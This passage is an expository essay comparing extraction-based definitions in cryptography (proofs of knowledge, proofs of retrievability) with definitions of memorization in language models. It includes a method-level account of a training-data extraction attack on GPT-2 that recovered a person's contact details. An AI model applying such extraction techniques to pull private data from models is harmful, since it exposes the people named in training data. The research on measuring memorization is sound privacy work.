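# Extraction as a Test of What Is Held: Memorization in Language Models and Proofs of Retrievability

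## What does it mean to define "holding" a text by extraction?

In computer science, extraction means recovering a particular string from a system by interacting with it, without first finding the string inside. Researchers who study language models (programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next) use extraction to tell whether a model has memorized a passage of its training data, the text it learned from. Cryptographers use it to tell whether a remote server still stores a customer's file. Both fields build definitions on extraction because an outsider cannot look inside the system and see the text, but no published work seems to compare their definitions at length.

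A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released for download, has about 70 billion of them, and nobody can point to the ones that make up a given page. Yet Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, obtained a near-perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from that model by giving it the first few words of the first chapter. In the copyright lawsuits over such models, authors call them giant copy machines, while technology companies call them collections of statistical correlations.

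A customer of an online backup service is in a similar position. The service may have deleted a rarely used file to save space, and the customer cannot inspect its disks. Downloading the file would show whether the service still has it, but the effort would defeat the purpose of storing it elsewhere. In *PORs*, Juels and Kaliski proposed a check that avoids this download. In their protocol, called a proof of retrievability (POR), passing short tests guarantees that the customer could recover the whole file.

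### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 1, an earlier Meta model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Given any sequence of tokens, the model scores every token that could come next, and a decoding rule turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The program adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process. The added tokens make up the continuation.

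Decoding rules differ in how much randomness they use. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt always yields the same continuation. Top-k decoding keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and samples the next token from the result.

The generation probability of a text is the chance that the model, given a certain prompt and decoding rule, produces exactly that text. It is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way. For a text of three tokens:

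Pr(s₁ s₂ s₃ | prompt) = Pr(s₁ | prompt) × Pr(s₂ | prompt, s₁) × Pr(s₃ | prompt, s₁, s₂)

Take the prompt "The lamp on the" and the text "quay burned green", with invented probabilities and each word counting as one token:

| Text so far | Two most probable next tokens |
|---|---|
| The lamp on the | table 0.50, quay 0.40 |
| The lamp on the quay | burned 0.90, glowed 0.06 |
| The lamp on the quay burned | green 0.80, red 0.10 |

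If the program draws from the whole vocabulary, the generation probability is 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.288. Under top-k decoding with k = 2, the three factors become 0.40/0.90, 0.90/0.96 and 0.80/0.90, and the product rises to about 0.370. Under greedy decoding, the probability is zero because the first token is always "table".

The usual test for memorization applies this arithmetic to a real passage. The tester splits a training passage into a prefix, which becomes the prompt, and a suffix, which the model should produce. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, ran this test on a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 1. Under top-k decoding with k = 40, the model produces the exact suffix with probability 0.1431, about one time in seven. Greedy decoding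 gives a slightly different wording. The tester can compute the probability without sampling, because one pass of the whole passage through the model yields every factor in the product.

If a model gave each token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 90 percent, it would still produce the whole suffix only about 0.5 percent of the time, so a probability of that size is large for a long text.

### Provers, witnesses and extractors

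In cryptography, the definition starts with a protocol between two programs, a prover and a verifier. The prover claims to have a witness, which is a string that can be checked against a public input. For example, a witness for a large number could be its factors, and a witness for a logical formula could be an assignment of true and false that satisfies it. The verifier sends the prover questions, then accepts or rejects the claim.

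Showing that a witness exists is different from showing that the prover has one. For example, one can prove that a number is composite, and therefore has nontrivial factors, without knowing those factors. A Stanford lecture gives a starker example, in which the witness is the exponent that turns a fixed base into a public number. In the protocol's arithmetic, every admissible public number has such an exponent, so a proof that one exists would be worthless. The verifier instead wants a proof of knowledge, which shows that the prover has the exponent.

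In the 1980s, Claus-Peter Schnorr devised a protocol for proving knowledge of a secret exponent. A small example uses remainders after division by 23, with 2 as the base. The prover's secret is 7 and the public number is 13, since 2⁷ = 128 leaves remainder 13. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so exponents count modulo 11.

1. The prover picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
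2. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 2.
3. The prover replies with its random number plus the challenge times the secret: 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁶ equals 8 × 13². Both leave remainder 18, so it accepts.

The random number masks the secret, so an honest verifier learns nothing about the secret from the exchange. Another algorithm, the extractor, runs the same prover through the steps above, then returns it to the moment just after it sent 8 and issues the challenge 5 instead. The reply is 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. Subtracting the second reply from the first cancels the random number and leaves 6 − 5 = (2 − 5) × secret, whose only solution modulo 11 is 7.

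The extractor can obtain the secret when the verifier cannot because it can rewind the prover to a saved state and make it reuse a random number, whereas the verifier interacts with the prover only once, live. Cryptography Engineering's *Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2017) justifies giving the extractor this power because nobody has to run an extractor during the protocol, and it is enough to show that one exists. If a program's replies, replayed from a saved state, suffice to compute the secret, then the secret was already available in the program. For servers, Juels and Kaliski give access to a memory dump or a backup tape as a physical counterpart of rewinding.

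### The Bellare–Goldreich definition

Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, supplied the definition on which later work relies. They read "the prover knows a witness" as "an efficient algorithm can compute a witness by using the prover as an oracle", that is, by putting questions to it and reading the answers. Write x for the public input, p(x) for the probability that the verifier accepts a given prover, and κ(x) for the knowledge error, roughly the probability that the verifier accepts a prover with no knowledge at all. A protocol is a proof of knowledge with error κ if two conditions hold. Some prover must make the verifier accept every time. And there must be one extractor that, for every prover with p(x) > κ(x), outputs a witness within an expected number of steps of at most

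f(x) / (p(x) − κ(x)),

where f(x) is a polynomial in the length of x.

An example of κ comes from a protocol about two graphs (networks of points and lines) that differ only in how their points are labelled. The witness is the relabelling that turns one graph into the other. The prover sends a relabelled copy of the first graph. The verifier picks one of the two originals at random and asks how it maps onto the copy. A prover that lacks the witness can guess which graph the verifier will pick and send a copy of that one, so it passes half the time, and κ = 1/2. For a prover that passes 75 percent of the time, the bound is 4f(x) steps; at 51 percent it is 100f(x), and at 50 percent there is no guarantee. Repeating the protocol for 20 rounds in sequence lowers κ to about one in a million.

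Earlier definitions instead guaranteed extraction only from provers whose chance of success stayed above some fixed inverse power of the input's length. Bellare and Goldreich objected that a chance can fall below every such threshold on some inputs and still be too large to ignore. Suppose Alice will send Bob the solution to a puzzle only once he has convinced her that he already has it. To show that she gives nothing away, one must be able to extract the solution from Bob whenever he convinces her, however rarely that happens. Under their bound, if the knowledge error is zero, extraction takes time roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that Bob convinces Alice. Extraction is needed only with probability p, so the average time stays polynomial.

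Measuring an extractor by its average running time also creates a problem, which Bellare and Goldreich later described in *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*. Suppose a prover tosses a coin at the start, and always convinces the verifier on heads but almost never on tails. It succeeds more than half the time, so extraction should be quick. But an extractor that uses only a single toss may get tails and run for an exponentially long time. They solve this by abandoning long runs and starting again with a fresh toss. Cryptographers now also use extractors with a strict time limit. Arnon, Mazor and colleagues (2026) obtain one in *Witness-Indistinguishable Arguments of Knowledge and One-Way Functions* by stopping the expected-time version after a set number of steps and accepting a small chance of failure.

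If a language model generates a text with probability p, extracting it takes 1/p attempts on average, or about seven for the *Gatsby* suffix. This has the same form as the bound with κ = 0, but p measures different things in the two cases. In a proof of knowledge, p is the probability of passing a short test, and the theorem turns success on that test into extraction of the whole witness. A generation probability is already the probability of getting the whole text, so extraction requires no such theorem.

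Provers and language models are more alike than the two kinds of probability are. Bellare and Goldreich model a prover as a function that takes the conversation so far and returns a probability distribution over the next message. A language model with fixed weights takes the text so far and returns a probability distribution over the next token. Anyone can rewind such a model by submitting the same prefix again or changing one token of it. The likeness is weaker for a commercial chat service, which may keep records and alter its answers.

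### Five things to fix

Definitions in both fields share a basic form, in which system X holds string s if an efficient procedure with access to X outputs s. Neither field states it this simply, since every system would then hold every string. For any string, a simple program can print it without using X. A usable definition has to exclude that program and its less obvious variants, which requires settling five questions.

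| | Proof of knowledge | Greedy prefix test on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any witness for x | The suffix of one training passage |
| Access | The prover's next message after any conversation, rewinding included | The model's greedy continuation of a prompt |
| Prior knowledge | x, without the prover's private input | The prefix |
| Budget | f(x)/(p(x) − κ(x)) expected steps | One continuation |
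| Check | Whether the output fits x | Exact match with the suffix |

The closest published counterpart is in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), which also defines an extraction procedure by five components: a model, a decoding policy, a rule for choosing prompts, a score, and a verification step that either declares the text memorized or makes no claim. The first three cover access and much of prior knowledge. The target is an input to the procedure, and the budget appears only later, in the definition of extractable memorization.

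The cryptographic definition is looser about what the extractor must recover. A formula may have many satisfying assignments, and the extractor succeeds if it finds any of them, even one the prover never used. Someone who asks whether a model holds a particular page is asking about one string, or that string with a few permitted changes.

An extraction test must limit what the extractor knows beforehand, because otherwise a program that already contains the text could pass by printing it. Bellare and Goldreich require a single extractor for all provers and all inputs, so that no particular witness can be written into it. They also withhold the prover's private input, which some earlier definitions gave the extractor and which may be the witness itself. For language models, two standard terms differ in what the extractor may know beforehand. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production)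 Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines discoverable memorization as allowing a prompt taken from the training passage itself, whereas extractable memorization requires that someone without the training data could construct the prompt.

The definition is also empty unless it limits the extractor's resources. An extractor with unlimited time can try every possible string until one passes the check, and a model that samples from its whole vocabulary will eventually produce any text.

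The check is easy in the standard cryptographic cases, because anyone can multiply the factors together or evaluate the formula. A paragraph of prose can't be checked this way, because the text alone doesn't show whether it came from the training data. Nasr and colleagues list recognizing training data as one of the two main obstacles in earlier extraction work, where researchers searched Google by hand for strings that a model produced. A storage customer can prepare for the check in advance. Juels and Kaliski assume that the file carries a short authentication code from before the upload, so the customer, who has the key, can tell a correct recovery from a corrupted one without keeping a second copy.

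## When does a server count as storing a file?

Juels and Kaliski begin with a check that uses a keyed hash function, which condenses a file and a secret key into a short value. Before uploading the file, the customer picks a key, computes the value and keeps both. Later the customer reveals the key and asks the server for the value. A server that has lost part of the file cannot compute the value, and it could not have done so in advance without the key. The check is convincing, but each key works only once, so a customer who plans a thousand checks has to store a thousand values. The server also has to read the entire file every time.

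A POR reduces both how much the customer stores and how much the server reads. In Juels and Kaliski's main scheme, the customer stores one key for all files and a small counter for each file. An audit is one round of challenge, response and verification, in which the server reads a few hundred or a few thousand blocks, however long the file is. Because the server leaves almost all of the file unread, the definition has to connect correct answers about a small part with recovery of the whole.

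### The Juels–Kaliski definition

A POR system consists of six functions.

| Function | Run by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| keygen | Customer | Generates a secret key K |
| encode | Customer | Turns the file F into a larger file F̃ for the server, and outputs a handle η that names it |
| challenge | Customer | Produces a challenge c about the file named η |
| respond | Server | Returns a response r to c |
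| verify | Customer | Outputs 1 if r is a valid response to c, and 0 if not |
| extract | Customer | Sends a series of challenges and computes F from the responses |

The customer's functions share a record, α, which holds data such as the number of challenges already used. Unlike the extractor in a proof of knowledge, extract is a working part of the system, and it queries the server through the same respond function that an audit uses.

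The security definition is a game against an adversary who controls the server. In the setup experiment, the customer generates K. The adversary may then, as often as it likes, choose files for the customer to encode, request challenges, submit responses and learn whether they pass, and make the customer extract files. At the end, the adversary picks one file, with handle η\*, and outputs a state δ, which is the only data the cheating server keeps. From then on, the server answers each challenge by a fixed rule, possibly a randomized one, with no memory of earlier challenges.

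In the challenge experiment, the customer issues one challenge about the chosen file and checks the server's response. Write S_chal for the probability that the response passes. Write S_ext for the probability that extract, which may question the same server repeatedly, returns exactly the file that the customer encoded. Both depend on α, δ and η\*, the outcome of the setup. The system is a (ρ, λ)-valid POR if, for every adversary with polynomial running time,

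Pr[ S_ext < 1 − ζ and S_chal ≥ λ ] ≤ ρ,

where the probability is over runs of the setup experiment. The number ζ is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any inverse power of the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. The number λ is a pass rate, and the definition promises nothing about servers that pass less often. The number ρ caps the chance that the adversary manages to set up a server that passes at rate λ or better although the customer cannot reliably recover the file from it.

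The guarantee covers only what the customer could compute from the server's responses. The server's owner could still pass every audit and then refuse to return the file.

Juels and Kaliski could not simply reuse Bellare and Goldreich's definition of a proof of knowledge, for three reasons. First, the prover and verifier in a proof of knowledge share a public input, whereas here the server may have only a file and the customer only keys. Second, no natural relation links the file to what the customer holds. The customer may have chosen the key before the file existed, and the key fits one file as well as another, but the extractor must recover the particular file that this customer uploaded. Third, it is useful to separate the ability to verify from the ability to extract, so the extractor may have a secret that the verifier lacks. A customer can then give an outside auditor the keys for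 checking responses and withhold the key that decrypts the file. In a lawsuit, counsel could use such keys to confirm that the other side has archived the documents on a list without yet reading them.

### The sentinel scheme

The main scheme hides random check blocks, called sentinels, among the blocks of the file. Juels and Kaliski work through an example with a 2-gigabyte file divided into 2²⁷ blocks of 128 bits. The encode function has four steps.

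1. **Error correction.** The customer groups the blocks into chunks of 223 and adds 32 check blocks to each. The resulting code can restore a chunk of 255 blocks if no more than 16 of them are wrong. The file now has 153,477,870 blocks.
2. **Encryption.** The customer encrypts each block separately, so that the loss of one block does not prevent the decryption of another.
3. **Sentinels.** The customer computes 1,000,000 sentinels from the key and appends them. A sentinel is as long as a block, and encrypted blocks look random, so the server cannot tell them apart.
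4. **Permutation.** The customer shuffles all the blocks into an order that depends on the key.

Sentinels typically take up about 2 percent of the stored file, but less than 1 percent in this example. The stored file is about 15 percent larger than the original, mostly because of the error-correcting code. The customer doesn't need to store the sentinels or their positions because both can be recomputed from the key.

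For an audit, the customer names the positions of some unused sentinels, and the server returns the blocks at those positions. If the server has lost 20 percent of all blocks at random, each sentinel survives with probability 0.8, so an audit of 100 sentinels passes with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the server has lost only 1 percent, the audit passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Almost every audit would miss a single lost block, although that block might contain an important figure in someone's accounts.

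The error-correcting code repairs these smaller losses. When 1 percent of blocks are lost, a chunk of 255 blocks loses two or three on average, well within the 16 that the code can repair. At 6 percent, the average is about 15, so many chunks lose more than 16 and the file can't be recovered, but the chance that 100 sentinels all survive is then only about 0.2 percent.

The shuffle matters as much as the encryption. If the server could tell which blocks belonged to one chunk, it could delete that chunk and leave every sentinel untouched. The customer would lose part of the file, but every audit would still pass.

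The extract algorithm recovers the file by requesting as many blocks as possible, reversing the shuffle, discarding the sentinels, decrypting the rest and correcting errors. If the result fails its authentication code, the algorithm requests every block many more times and takes the majority answer for each, in case the server responds at random.

The security theorem puts numbers on this argument. It counts a block as corrupted if the server returns it correctly less than three-quarters of the time. Let ε be the corrupted fraction of the data blocks and unused sentinels, and q the number of sentinels in an audit. Each requested sentinel comes back wrong with probability of at least ε/4, so the audit passes with probability below (1 − ε/4)^q. For ε = 0.5 percent and q = 1,000, this is 28.7 percent. The chance that such corruption puts more than 16 bad blocks into any chunk is at most

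C × e^(16 − μ) × (16/μ)^(−16),

where C = 601,874 is the number of chunks and μ ≈ 1.29 bounds the average number of corrupted blocks in a chunk. The result is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. In the terms of the definition, then, λ is 0.287 and ρ is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. A server that passes at least 28.7 percent of its audits yields the whole file, except with a chance of less than one in 200,000.

If a server has corrupted 0.5 percent of the blocks, the chance that it passes twelve audits in a row is below one in a million. The bound is pessimistic for a server that has deleted the blocks, because it passes a single audit with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. The example has enough sentinels for 1,000 audits, or one a day for almost three years. After that the customer has none left, because the server knows where the used ones are.

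A weak point of the proof is its assumption that the server's errors on different blocks are independent. A server that returned everything correctly 40 percent of the time and nothing correctly otherwise would pass 40 percent of its audits, but a majority vote over its answers would fail. Juels and Kaliski exclude such servers by assumption.

A sentinel is also independent of the file's contents, so a correct response to an audit contains no information about the file. The response is evidence that the server stores the file only because the server cannot treat sentinels differently from data. In a proof of knowledge such as Schnorr's protocol, by contrast, the response depends on the witness.

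### From passed audits to the whole file

In many other schemes, the server computes its responses from the file. Paterson, Stinson and Upadhyay (2018) give a more direct argument for these schemes in *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability*. The argument does not use encryption or assume any limit on the server's computing power.

In one kind of scheme, a challenge is a position from 1 to n, and the correct response is the block at that position in the encoded file. The encoding turns each possible file into a codeword, a sequence of n blocks, and any two codewords differ in at least d positions. The extractor sends the server all n challenges and records the answers in order. The resulting sequence is the true codeword with errors wherever the server answered wrongly. The extractor then finds the codeword that differs from this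 sequence in the fewest positions and outputs the corresponding file.

Let succ be the fraction of challenges that the server answers correctly. The row differs from the true codeword in δ = n(1 − succ) positions. The codeword that the extractor picks differs from the row in at most δ positions too, because the true codeword was among the candidates. The picked codeword and the true one therefore differ in at most 2δ positions. If 2δ is less than d, they must be the same codeword. Extraction therefore always succeeds when

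succ > 1 − d/(2n).

With n = 1,000 and d = 400, the server has to answer more than 80 percent of all challenges correctly. Without redundancy, two files may differ in a single block, so d = 1 and the threshold rises to 99.95 percent. The server then has to answer all 1,000 challenges correctly.

The same reasoning covers challenges of any kind. Let γ be the number of possible challenges, and let d\* be the smallest number of them on which two different files require different responses. The condition becomes succ > 1 − d\*/(2γ). If each challenge asks for ℓ blocks at once, it becomes

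succ > 1/2 + C(n − d, ℓ) / (2 C(n, ℓ)),

where C(n, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ blocks out of n. For ℓ = 10 in the same example, the threshold drops from 80 percent to about 50.3 percent, since two different files now disagree on nearly every challenge. It cannot drop below one half. A server might answer half of the challenges from one file and half from another, and its answers would then be equally close to both.

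An audit samples only a few challenges, so the customer has to estimate succ. Paterson and colleagues use an ordinary statistical test. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the server answers 87 of 100 random challenges correctly. A server at or below the threshold would do this well at most 4.7 percent of the time, so at the usual 5 percent level the customer can conclude that the file is recoverable. With 86 correct answers the figure is about 8 percent, and the customer should keep testing. An unlucky sample can mislead the customer about succ, but if succ is above the threshold, the file can always be recovered.

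The paper also bounds how much of the recovered file could have come from somewhere other than the server. If extraction always succeeds, the information in the file cannot exceed the information the customer stores plus the information in the server's responses. A customer who keeps only a short key must therefore get nearly all of a long, unpredictable file from the server. This inequality serves the same purpose as Bellare and Goldreich's single extractor in a proof of knowledge, because it rules out an extractor that already contained the answer.

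### Short answers and a protocol that fails

A server can shorten its reply by combining the requested blocks into one, but the extractor then has to separate them. Juels and Kaliski faced this problem with sentinels. If the server sends only a hash of the requested blocks, it is unclear how an efficient extractor could work. If it sends the exclusive-or of the blocks (a bit-by-bit sum), they add a second exclusive-or over a random subset that the customer picks. The extractor can then rewind the server, vary the subset and isolate one block at a time.

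In *Compact Proofs of Retrievability* (2008), Shacham and Waters published schemes with short replies and unlimited audits, along with the first security proofs in this model that hold against arbitrary servers. In the version that only the key holder can verify, the customer picks a secret number a and a secret function f, which gives a random-looking number for each position in the file. Block i, with value mᵢ, gets the tag tᵢ = f(i) + a × mᵢ. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The server stores the blocks and the tags.

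A challenge lists some positions and gives each a random weight. The server replies with the weighted sum of the blocks, μ, and the weighted sum of the tags, τ. The customer accepts if τ equals a × μ plus the weighted sum of the values f(i).

In a small example, the prime is 101, a = 7, f(1) = 40 and f(2) = 9. Blocks with values 12 and 30 get the tags 23 and 17. With weights 3 and 5, the server's reply is μ = 85 and τ = 53. The customer computes 7 × 85 + 3 × 40 + 5 × 9 = 760, which leaves remainder 53 when divided by 101, and accepts because this equals τ. To report 86 instead of 85, a server would have to raise τ by a, which it does not know. With a prime of realistic size, guessing a is practically impossible. The key must stay secret because, as Paterson and colleagues show, a server that learns it can pass every audit with a different file, and the extractor then returns the wrong file.

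Each accepted reply is a linear equation in the blocks, with weights that the customer knows. The extractor runs many audits, discards the rejected replies and collects equations until it can solve for enough blocks. An erasure code then fills in the rest. Suppose the code can restore the file from any half of its blocks, and each audit requests l blocks. A server that kept only half would have all l requested blocks with probability of about 1/2^l, and it could pass by lucky weights with probability of about one over the number of possible weights. Extraction works for any server whose pass rate is appreciably above the sum of these two probabilities. With 80 blocks per audit and 80-bit weights, that includes a server that passes one audit in a million.

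This is far below the threshold of one half in the coding argument because the tags let the extractor check individual answers. It can discard the wrong ones and work with a small minority of correct ones, whereas an extractor that cannot check answers needs most of them to be right. In *Proofs of Retrievability*, Bowers, Juels and Oprea place the sentinel scheme among those that need an error rate below one half, and Shacham and Waters's scheme among those that tolerate a rate close to 1. They doubt that the gap matters much in practice, because audits would soon expose a server that fails more than half of them. Shacham and Waters value the wider range because an unreliable connection between auditor and server could also cause many failures, and the customer's guarantee should not depend on the cause.

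Shacham and Waters show that the protocol is insecure without the random weights, though dropping them would save a good deal of computation. Suppose a file has four unrelated blocks, A, B, C and D, and each challenge is a request for the plain sum of two of them. The server deletes all four blocks and keeps only the three numbers A + D, B − D and C + D.

| Challenge | Correct answer | Server's answer |
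|---|---|---|
| A and B | A + B | (A + D) + (B − D) = A + B |
| A and C | A + C | (A + D) + (C + D), wrong |
| B and C | B + C | (B − D) + (C + D) = B + C |
| A and D | A + D | A + D |
| B and D | B + D | B − D, wrong |
| C and D | C + D | C + D |

The server passes four of the six challenges. Yet for any value of D there are values of A, B and C that fit the three numbers it stores, so nobody can recover any block from them. In a long file the server chooses the plus and minus signs at random and does the same with the tags. Its answer is correct whenever the signs happen to cancel, which happens almost 9 percent of the time with 80 blocks per challenge. Random weights defeat the attack because the signs no longer cancel. For A and B with weights 3 and 5, the server would compute 3A + 5B − 2D instead of 3A + 5B.

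This server would pass 9 percent of the time under a definition based only on the audit, and nothing would seem wrong. The failure appears only when the definition also requires an extractor, because none can exist for this server.

### Weaker definitions of possession

The unweighted protocol closely resembles a faster variant of a scheme in *Provable data possession at untrusted stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007). Their model, provable data possession, appeared in the same year as PORs. The customer tags each block, keeps a small, constant amount of data, and audits the server by sampling blocks at random. In the formal game, the server receives the blocks and their tags, then a challenge naming some of the blocks. It wins if its proof passes.

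The definition is meant to establish only that the server has most of the data, so it does not require an encoding that would allow the rest to be rebuilt from that portion. Sampling alone is good at establishing this. Paterson and colleagues report the parameters that Ateniese and colleagues proposed. If the server would answer 99 percent of challenges correctly, 300 challenges expose at least one error with probability 95 percent, and 460 do so with probability 99 percent, regardless of the file's size.

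Shacham and Waters reject this standard for practical storage. They argue that a customer would be unhappy to lose 10 percent of a file of accounts, and that a compressed file is useless without its compression tables, even if all its other blocks survive. For the faster variant, Ateniese and colleagues claim only that the server has the sum of the requested blocks. They calculate that a server would have to store 10¹⁴⁰ blocks to be certain of cheating successfully. The attack with plus and minus signs succeeds less often, but it needs no more storage than storing the file honestly.

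The two sides also differ over whether possession needs an extractor. Bowers and colleagues describe provable data possession as a definition that does not specify one. Shacham and Waters hold that even this weaker definition needs extraction, and that Ateniese and colleagues offered only an intuitive argument for it. The objection is strong because, without extraction, it is hard to say what the server possesses. In the four-block example, a server can answer correctly about sums even though no individual block can be recovered.

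Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum proposed an earlier definition in work on checking the contents of an untrusted memory. In their model, the server is a memory that the verifier can read directly. The verifier encodes the file, attaches an authentication code to each block and reads a few blocks at random. The model leaves out servers that run their own program and give inconsistent answers, or that reply with a combination of blocks, so Juels and Kaliski hold that it does not really define an extractor. Shacham and Waters see the same basic idea in both models, except that Naor and Rothblum's extractor receives the server's memory and Juels and Kaliski's receives its program.

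The models also differ in what the adversary may learn. Naor and Rothblum's adversary must fix the memory's contents before any audit, so a one-bit authentication code per block is enough. The Juels–Kaliski adversary can first take part in many audits and learn which responses pass. Shacham and Waters defend this stronger model with the case of several verifiers who audit the same server without communicating. A cheating server could use a failed audit with one verifier to prepare for the next.

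Juels and Kaliski also consider a stricter sense of storage, in which speed matters. A company might move a file from fast disks to slow tape and still return it eventually. But if the contract promises fast access, the customer can count any block that arrives too late as missing, so the audit tests whether the file can be retrieved within the agreed time.

### Files that change

The sentinel scheme suits archives that never change. If the customer rewrites a few blocks, the server learns that those blocks are not sentinels and can delete them with little risk of being caught. A dynamic POR allows reading and writing as well as audits. It requires the server to hold the latest version of the file, so a server with only an older version does not count as storing the file.

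The definitions for this setting differ in what they give the extractor. Cash and colleagues let it rewind the server to its state before any audit the server passes. Shi and colleagues, and later *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (Anthoine, Dumas and colleagues, 2021), give it only the customer's information and the transcripts of successful audits. In their game, the adversary first chooses the file and any sequence of reads, writes and audits. The customer then runs a fixed number of audits. The adversary wins if the server passes at least half of these audits and the extractor, using the transcripts of those it passed, fails to output the current file.

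An extractor that uses transcripts requires less than one that rewinds the server, since an ordinary customer collects transcripts anyway. Anthoine and colleagues still do not expect anyone to run their extractor. An honest server returns the file through ordinary reads, and the extractor is used to prove that a server that passes the audits is storing the file.

Their protocol shows how to recover a file from transcripts. It arranges the file as a square table of numbers, M. The customer picks a secret list of numbers, u, with one number for each row, then computes a second secret list, v, by summing each column's entries weighted by u. In an audit, the customer sends a random list x, and the server returns y = Mx. The customer accepts if u · y = v · x, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

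Let M have the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and let u = (5, 1). Then v = uM = (13, 9). For x = (1, 2), the server returns y = (4, 11), which passes the check because u·y and v·x both equal 31. In a second audit with x = (0, 1), the server returns (1, 4), the second column of M. Subtracting twice this column from the first reply leaves (2, 3), the first column, so the two transcripts together determine all of M. For a file of N bits, the extractor needs roughly √N successful audits. To change an entry, the customer updates v, and a tree of hash values lets the customer confirm that each read returns the current data.

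The server stores the file unchanged, with very little extra data, but it must read the whole file in every audit. Anthoine and colleagues audited a one-terabyte file on Google's cloud service in just under five minutes, for less than eight cents. They found that earlier schemes of comparable strength needed between two and ten times the original file's size in permanent storage.

They also prove that no scheme can avoid this trade-off entirely. Let t be the number of steps in an audit, s the number of extra bits that the server stores and c the number of bits that the customer stores. Unless t is more than a quarter of N,

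(s + c) × t / log₂ t ≥ N/12.

The proof considers a server that flips a small number of randomly chosen bits. An audit that reads few bits will probably miss all of them and pass, but if the stored data has too little redundancy, no algorithm can recover the original file. Any protocol whose audits read few bits therefore needs redundant storage. The bound on how much is loose, though. For a one-terabyte file and an audit of about a million steps, it requires less than two megabytes of extra storage, and every known scheme uses far more.

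Later work has varied the definition. In *Proofs of Retrievability via Hardness Amplification*, Dodis, Vadhan and Wichs (2009) distinguish schemes that allow a limited number of audits from schemes that allow unlimited audits. They also distinguish between requiring only that the server's responses determine the file and requiring that an efficient algorithm can compute the file from them. In *Is extracting data the same as possessing data?*, Stinson and Upadhyay (2013) question whether retrievability is the right criterion and propose a new security definition.

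Recent papers have put the older definitions to new uses. *chainBoost* (2024) applies Shacham and Waters's publicly verifiable scheme to blockchain markets, where strangers sell storage to one another. The server derives the challenge from the hash of the latest block, so it can produce a proof without waiting for a verifier. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) deals with organizations that share data and log what they exchange. A log entry becomes misleading if one organization later deletes or alters the data on its own. Possession and retrievability schemes can show that a party still has certain data, but they do not tie the data to the exchange in which the party received it. The paper's framework adds that link.

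## When does a language model count as having memorized a text?

A storage customer prepares a file before uploading it, and later audits depend on that preparation. Web pages get no such preparation before a company trains a language model on them, so a tester has only the model's output and sometimes a copy of the training data. Between 2020 and 2023, overlapping groups of researchers wrote definitions of memorization for this situation that differ mainly in who chooses the prompt and what that person may know.

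Suppose one web page in a model's training data reads "Dana Reyes, plumber, Leith. My phone number is 555-6789", and no other page contains the number. Whether the model has memorized the number depends on the definition of memorization.

### Any prompt that works

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, defined extraction through the model's most probable output. A string s of N tokens is extractable from a model f if there is a prefix c for which

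s = arg max f(s′ | c), over all strings s′ of N tokens,

where f(s′ | c) is the generation probability of s′ after the prompt c. In plain words, some prompt makes s the model's most probable output of that length. The prompt can be anything. If the most probable continuation of "Call Dana Reyes the plumber on" is 555-6789, the number is extractable, even though those words appear nowhere on the page.

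Carlini and colleagues took the idea loosely from the definitions of knowledge in interactive proofs, but they left out a central requirement. Bellare and Goldreich's extractor is an algorithm that must find the witness within a stated time. Carlini and colleagues' definition requires only that the prompt exist, not that anyone have a method for finding it.

No computer can compare every possible string of 50 tokens to find the most likely one, so in practice tests use the output of the model's usual decoding rule, such as greedy decoding. That output may not be the most likely string. After "The lamp on the", greedy decoding starts with "table" if that is the most likely next word, even if "quay burned green" is the most likely three-word continuation.

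The definition also leaves out the training data. A prompt that asks a model to repeat a sentence makes almost any string extractable, a flaw that the paper acknowledges and avoids by using only short prompts. Under a further definition, a string is k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and appears in at most k training examples. For GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Carlini and colleagues attacked, an example is one web page. Dana's number would be 1-eidetic memorized, even if the page repeated it at the bottom. If thirty directories copied the page, the number would qualify only for k of 31 or more. Low values of k are more worrying because a text that appears on few pages is more likely to be private. Read literally, "at most k" also covers a string that appears in no example, but the paper's informal description requires the string to come from the training data.

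Carlini and colleagues' attack on GPT-2 used no knowledge of its training data. They could prompt the model and read its probabilities, but they did not use its weights. They generated many samples and selected 1,800 to which GPT-2 gave an unusually high probability compared with a reference, such as a second model. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training text. In one case, they recovered a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number.

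### The passage's own beginning

An attack of this kind finds only what its prompts happen to reach. To measure more, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, took the prompts from the training data itself. For a model f, they call a string s "extractable with k tokens of context" if some string p, exactly k tokens long, meets two conditions:

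- the training data contains p followed directly by s, and
- f produces s when prompted with p under greedy decoding.

The letter k now counts tokens in the prompt instead of documents. The paper's example is the four-word prompt "My phone number is", followed by the number 555-6789.

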